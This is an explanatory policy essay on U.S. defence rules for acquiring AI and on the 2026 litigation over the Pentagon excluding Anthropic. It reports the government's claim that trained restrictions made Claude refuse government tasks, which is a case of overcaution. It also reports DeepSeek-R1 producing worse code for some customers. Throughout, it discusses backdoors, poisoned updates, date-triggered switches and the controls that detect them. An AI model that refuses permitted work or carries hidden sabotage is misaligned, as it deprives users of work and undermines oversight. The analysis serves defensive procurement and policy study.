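An agency can vet and monitor its own staff, but it must control its suppliers mostly through law and contracts. In the United States, the main new rules for AI bought for defence are in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the annual defence policy law, enacted on 18 December 2025. Within three months the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic from its supply chain, and two courts had to consider what harm a supplier could do through a model it had already delivered.

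### What the 2026 defence act asks for

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to put a department-wide cybersecurity policy for AI in place. The policy must cover seven threats: "model serialization attacks" (model files that run hidden code), "model tampering", "model extraction" (copying a model, for example from its answers), data leakage, prompt injection, jailbreaks and supply chain attacks. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. By 31 August the Secretary had to report to Congress on how well the department's existing practices worked, including the risks from AI software that staff use without authorisation.

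U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) matters more to suppliers because it requires the Secretary to develop a security framework for the AI the department acquires and to make contractors follow it. The definition of this AI expressly includes model weights, along with source code, training data and the software used to evaluate a model. The table lists the main risks the framework must cover, with an example of each.

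| Risk, in the words of Section 1513 | Example |
|---|---|
| "insider threat risks" | An administrator copies the weights onto a drive |
| "counterfeit parts or data poisoning risks" | A poisoned document teaches a model a trigger |
| "adversarial tampering with artificial intelligence systems" | An engineer swaps an adapter |
| "unintended exposure or theft of artificial intelligence systems or data" | A contractor leaks a model it received for testing |

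The insider risk that Section 1513 names comes from the department's own workforce. The framework must cover "all relevant aspects" of security, so the department can also include the developer's researchers and the cloud company's administrators. This would be wise because both groups have access to the weights.

The contract rules will apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI under an agreement with the department. They clearly cover a cloud operator that runs a classified region. It is less clear whether they cover a developer whose model reaches the department only through another company's contract, or a firm that repairs the cloud operator's servers. The department could cover both by making its contractors pass the rules on to their subcontractors.

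For the most capable AI, the strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems. A developer might then have to guard weights in its own data centre about as carefully as the government guards secrets, which would make them harder to steal before delivery. However, the Secretary must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development, so the final rules could be much milder. Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* explains that the framework will become part of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, an existing scheme for assessing defence contractors that handle certain kinds of regulated data.

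Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework, only a 180-day deadline for a progress update to Congress. The framework doesn't bind any contractor until the department changes its procurement rules or takes similar action. All the deadlines in the two sections have passed, but outsiders may not be able to tell whether the department met them. The Act requires it to send the report and the update to congressional committees, but not to publish them or the policy.

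According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), another section of the Act creates a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing models, including testing procedures and security requirements. A separate section directs the head of the NSA to develop guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states, and a third covers the use of publicly available models in classified environments.

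The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, a draft of part of the following year's bill, includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for deploying models rapidly. Incident reporting could alert an isolated site to a fault that another site has found in the same model. Rapid deployment would get fixes to the isolated site sooner but could leave less time for acceptance tests. Congress can still change or drop either proposal.

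The European Union leaves most of these requirements to its member states. Article 2(3) of its AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. But Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. A European defence ministry that buys such a model therefore has some legal assurance about the developer's security, but the exemption leaves the ministry's classified system to national rules.

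### Excluding a model by where it came from

Section 1532 of the American act bans the department from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek and from High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind it. The Congressional Research Service says the ban also covers AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for research, training and evaluation, or for activities such as counterterrorism and counterintelligence. A separate instruction requires intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek and its successors from their systems.

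Such a ban is easy to apply when a Chinese company sells its own model. It is harder to apply to open-weight models, because anyone can download one, retrain it and sell the result under a new name. Cursor's Composer 2 is an American product built this way on a Chinese model. Whether a ban covers such a product depends on whether "origin" means the seller's nationality or the source of the weights.

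| Product | Judged by the seller | Judged by the weights |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company sells its own model | Excluded | Excluded |
| An American company retrains a Chinese model | Allowed | Excluded |
| A Chinese company retrains an American model | Excluded | Unclear, since companies in both countries shaped the weights |
| An American company trains its own model on a Chinese model's answers | Allowed | Probably allowed |

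Judging a product by its weights rather than its name better reflects the risk of sabotage, because a backdoor can survive the buyer's retraining. Accidental faults, such as DeepSeek-R1's tendency to write worse code for certain customers, can also carry over to the retrained product.

There is still a case for judging a model by its seller. Critics often object that DeepSeek's chatbot stores users' data in China, but an air-gapped copy can't do that. An American company that retrains and tests a Chinese model also takes legal responsibility for the result. A strict rule keeps the department from using some of the best open-weight models, which it could run without depending on any supplier's goodwill.

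Either way, the department has to know what a product was built from, and the seller may be the only one who knows. A contract can require the seller to name the base model, and ancestry tests can help check a doubtful claim. These tests may miss a model trained only on another model's outputs, because it contains none of the other model's weights. Excluding products by origin does not protect against a dishonest employee at an approved American company.

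### What the Pentagon said Anthropic might do

Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for many purposes but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. In March 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. The designation raised the technical question of whether a supplier can change or switch off a model that is already running on a classified network.

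Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, set out the government's fear in a memorandum dated 2 March. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes him as writing that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned of "hidden biases or backdoors", and of "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. In a court declaration on 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the department's use of Claude before or during an operation.

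A week later Michael filed a second declaration that discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. By summer, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update, and that real-time access to the installed model was not the department's "true concern".

### What Anthropic could reach

Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, said in a court declaration that the company's role ends when it hands a model to the department or to a main defence contractor. After that, Ramasamy said, the model doesn't change on its own, and Anthropic can't access it, alter it, shut it down or read the department's prompts. To change how Claude behaves, Anthropic has to train a new model and deliver it as a replacement.

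The cloud provider and the department then test each replacement before anyone approves it for operations. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic responds to their questions but does not run or supervise the tests.

Ramasamy works for a company with a great deal at stake, but the government, which controls the networks, didn't contradict him. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found nothing in the government's record about how Anthropic could technically disable Claude or use a backdoor. His account fits what is known about these deployments, since installed weights are ordinary files and only someone inside the network can replace them.

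Some kinds of switch could work even if the developer has no access after delivery, since a backdoor triggered by the date needs no outside contact. The developer would have to plant it before delivery, so cutting off access afterwards would not prevent it. There is no public evidence that Claude contains such a backdoor.

Other suppliers can keep some control over an installed model by holding the decryption key, requiring the system to contact their servers to keep running, or having engineers with accounts on the network. The connected version of Google's Gemini hardware must stay connected to Google, though the air-gapped version doesn't. OpenAI can update the filters around its model and has engineers with security clearances working with the government. Based on these public descriptions, Anthropic had less control over the running system than OpenAI, which the Pentagon kept as a supplier.

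### Two laws and two rulings

The department relied on two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts. Under both statutes, the Secretary must determine in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The statutes define supply-chain risk differently, and the differences probably mattered.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
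|---|---|---|
| Passed by Congress | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who might do the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Exclusion upheld by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

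Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had already blocked the designation provisionally in March. In August, she ruled that the older law applies to covert acts and hacks, not to an open disagreement over contract terms. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case against Anthropic in particular rested on distrust of the company. Lin observed that many suppliers could hide unwanted functions in an update, but she saw no reason to think Anthropic would.

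Lin also found serious faults in the department's procedure. She found no evidence that it had considered less intrusive measures. Its own regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. Her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

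Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that this gives too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer also filed a brief supporting the government in the other case. The objection raises a reasonable concern about reliability, since a model can fail at a bad moment without malicious intent from its supplier, but that concern is different from sabotage.

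The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to the department's position. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a risk covered by the 2018 law. The majority relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. A dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure that Claude would perform as needed.

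These reasons don't depend on any ability to reach an installed model. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, had told lawyers at the hearing in May to "forget about the concern about the kill switch in real time", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). He was more interested in whether the model was unpredictable. The government's lawyer stressed trust and the prospect that Anthropic would add new restrictions.

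Both incidents look less alarming in Lin's account. The government repeatedly cited a refusal by Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but the agency was using the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in the overseas operation, but the company took no action to stop it, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department before the designation that he had no objection.

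The appeals court's reasoning could apply to many companies besides Anthropic, because nearly every AI company trains its models to refuse some requests. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens the meaning of supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. The government could answer that its case also rested on Anthropic's rejection of a contract term the department considered essential.

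On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case. Unless the full court does so and rules differently, the department can use the 2018 law to keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for the department, even though Lin has struck down the designation under the older law.

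### Altering, shaping and withholding

The government shifted in its arguments between three powers that a supplier might have. Each calls for different controls, because a control that works well against one may do nothing about another.

| Power | Controls that address it | Controls that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Altering installed weights | No supplier accounts; two people to approve each replacement; hash checks before loading; keys held by the government | Tests before acceptance |
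| Shaping a model before delivery | Tests on the agency's own tasks; comparison with a trusted earlier version or another company's model; training records | The air gap, hashes and signatures |
| Refusing future updates | Contract terms; a second supplier; software that can switch between models | Any check on the installed files |

An agency can largely remove the first power without trusting the supplier. It can refuse to give the supplier's staff accounts, and it can disconnect the server during acceptance testing to see whether the model stops. It should also restart the model while the server is disconnected, because some systems need the supplier's key only when they load the weights. If the agency wants the supplier's engineers on site, it can limit them to the filters and give only its own staff write access to the weights.

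The second power is much harder to control. Restrictions that a developer openly trains into a model are the easier part, because testers can run the model on tasks from past operations and count the refusals. If a model refuses one legitimate request in 500, a test of 2,000 varied requests would produce about four refusals on average, and almost certainly at least one. The test is weaker for a new kind of crisis, because no past tasks resemble it.

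Hidden sabotage is harder to find. Lin faulted the department's record for not explaining why tests before deployment would be insufficient to find hidden biases. The government could have made a better argument by citing research on backdoors, which shows that questioning a model rarely sets off a hidden trigger. But this is true of every company's models, so excluding Anthropic reduces the risk only if Anthropic is more likely to sabotage a model than the companies that replace it.

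The government's own conduct is mixed evidence on whether Anthropic would poison a model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records that the department's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. After the designation, other agencies discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model for sensitive work. But relations had become bitter by March, and a customer may reasonably prefer not to depend on a company it is fighting in public. The dispute is a good reason to change suppliers, which ordinary procurement law allows, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic would poison a model.

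Using models from two companies offers some protection that doesn't depend on judging anyone's motives. An intelligence agency could have both models summarise the same reports, then send any serious disagreement to an analyst. If an employee at one supplier had trained its model to leave out a certain shipping company, the other model would probably still mention it. The agency would need more hardware and have a second set of weights to protect. The comparison could fail if both models had learned from the same poisoned data.

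The third power is refusing updates, which leaves the installed copy working but increasingly out of date. Axios reported an argument at the May hearing that AI "three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today". Given the recent lag of open-weight models, a frozen copy of a leading model might stay ahead of them for only four to seven months. The department might have to wait longer for a permitted substitute, because several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and Section 1532 excludes them.

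The department ended the relationship but still needed Anthropic for a while. Hegseth ordered the company to keep providing its services for up to six months, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the transition. On 5 March the department's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September. Vincent reported on 11 September that about a tenth of the classified work had not yet moved. Lin's injunction may have eased the deadline, but the delay suggests that a department without a second supplier ready should expect changing suppliers to take at least half a year.

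A contract can reduce this dependence by giving the government the right to keep running the version it has, several months' notice before deliveries stop, and help with faults in the meantime. But a contract can't easily make a company train a good new model for a customer it no longer wants. Hegseth had warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions. That might have secured deliveries, but the department would have been relying on models trained by people forced to work for it, which makes sabotage before delivery a more serious worry.
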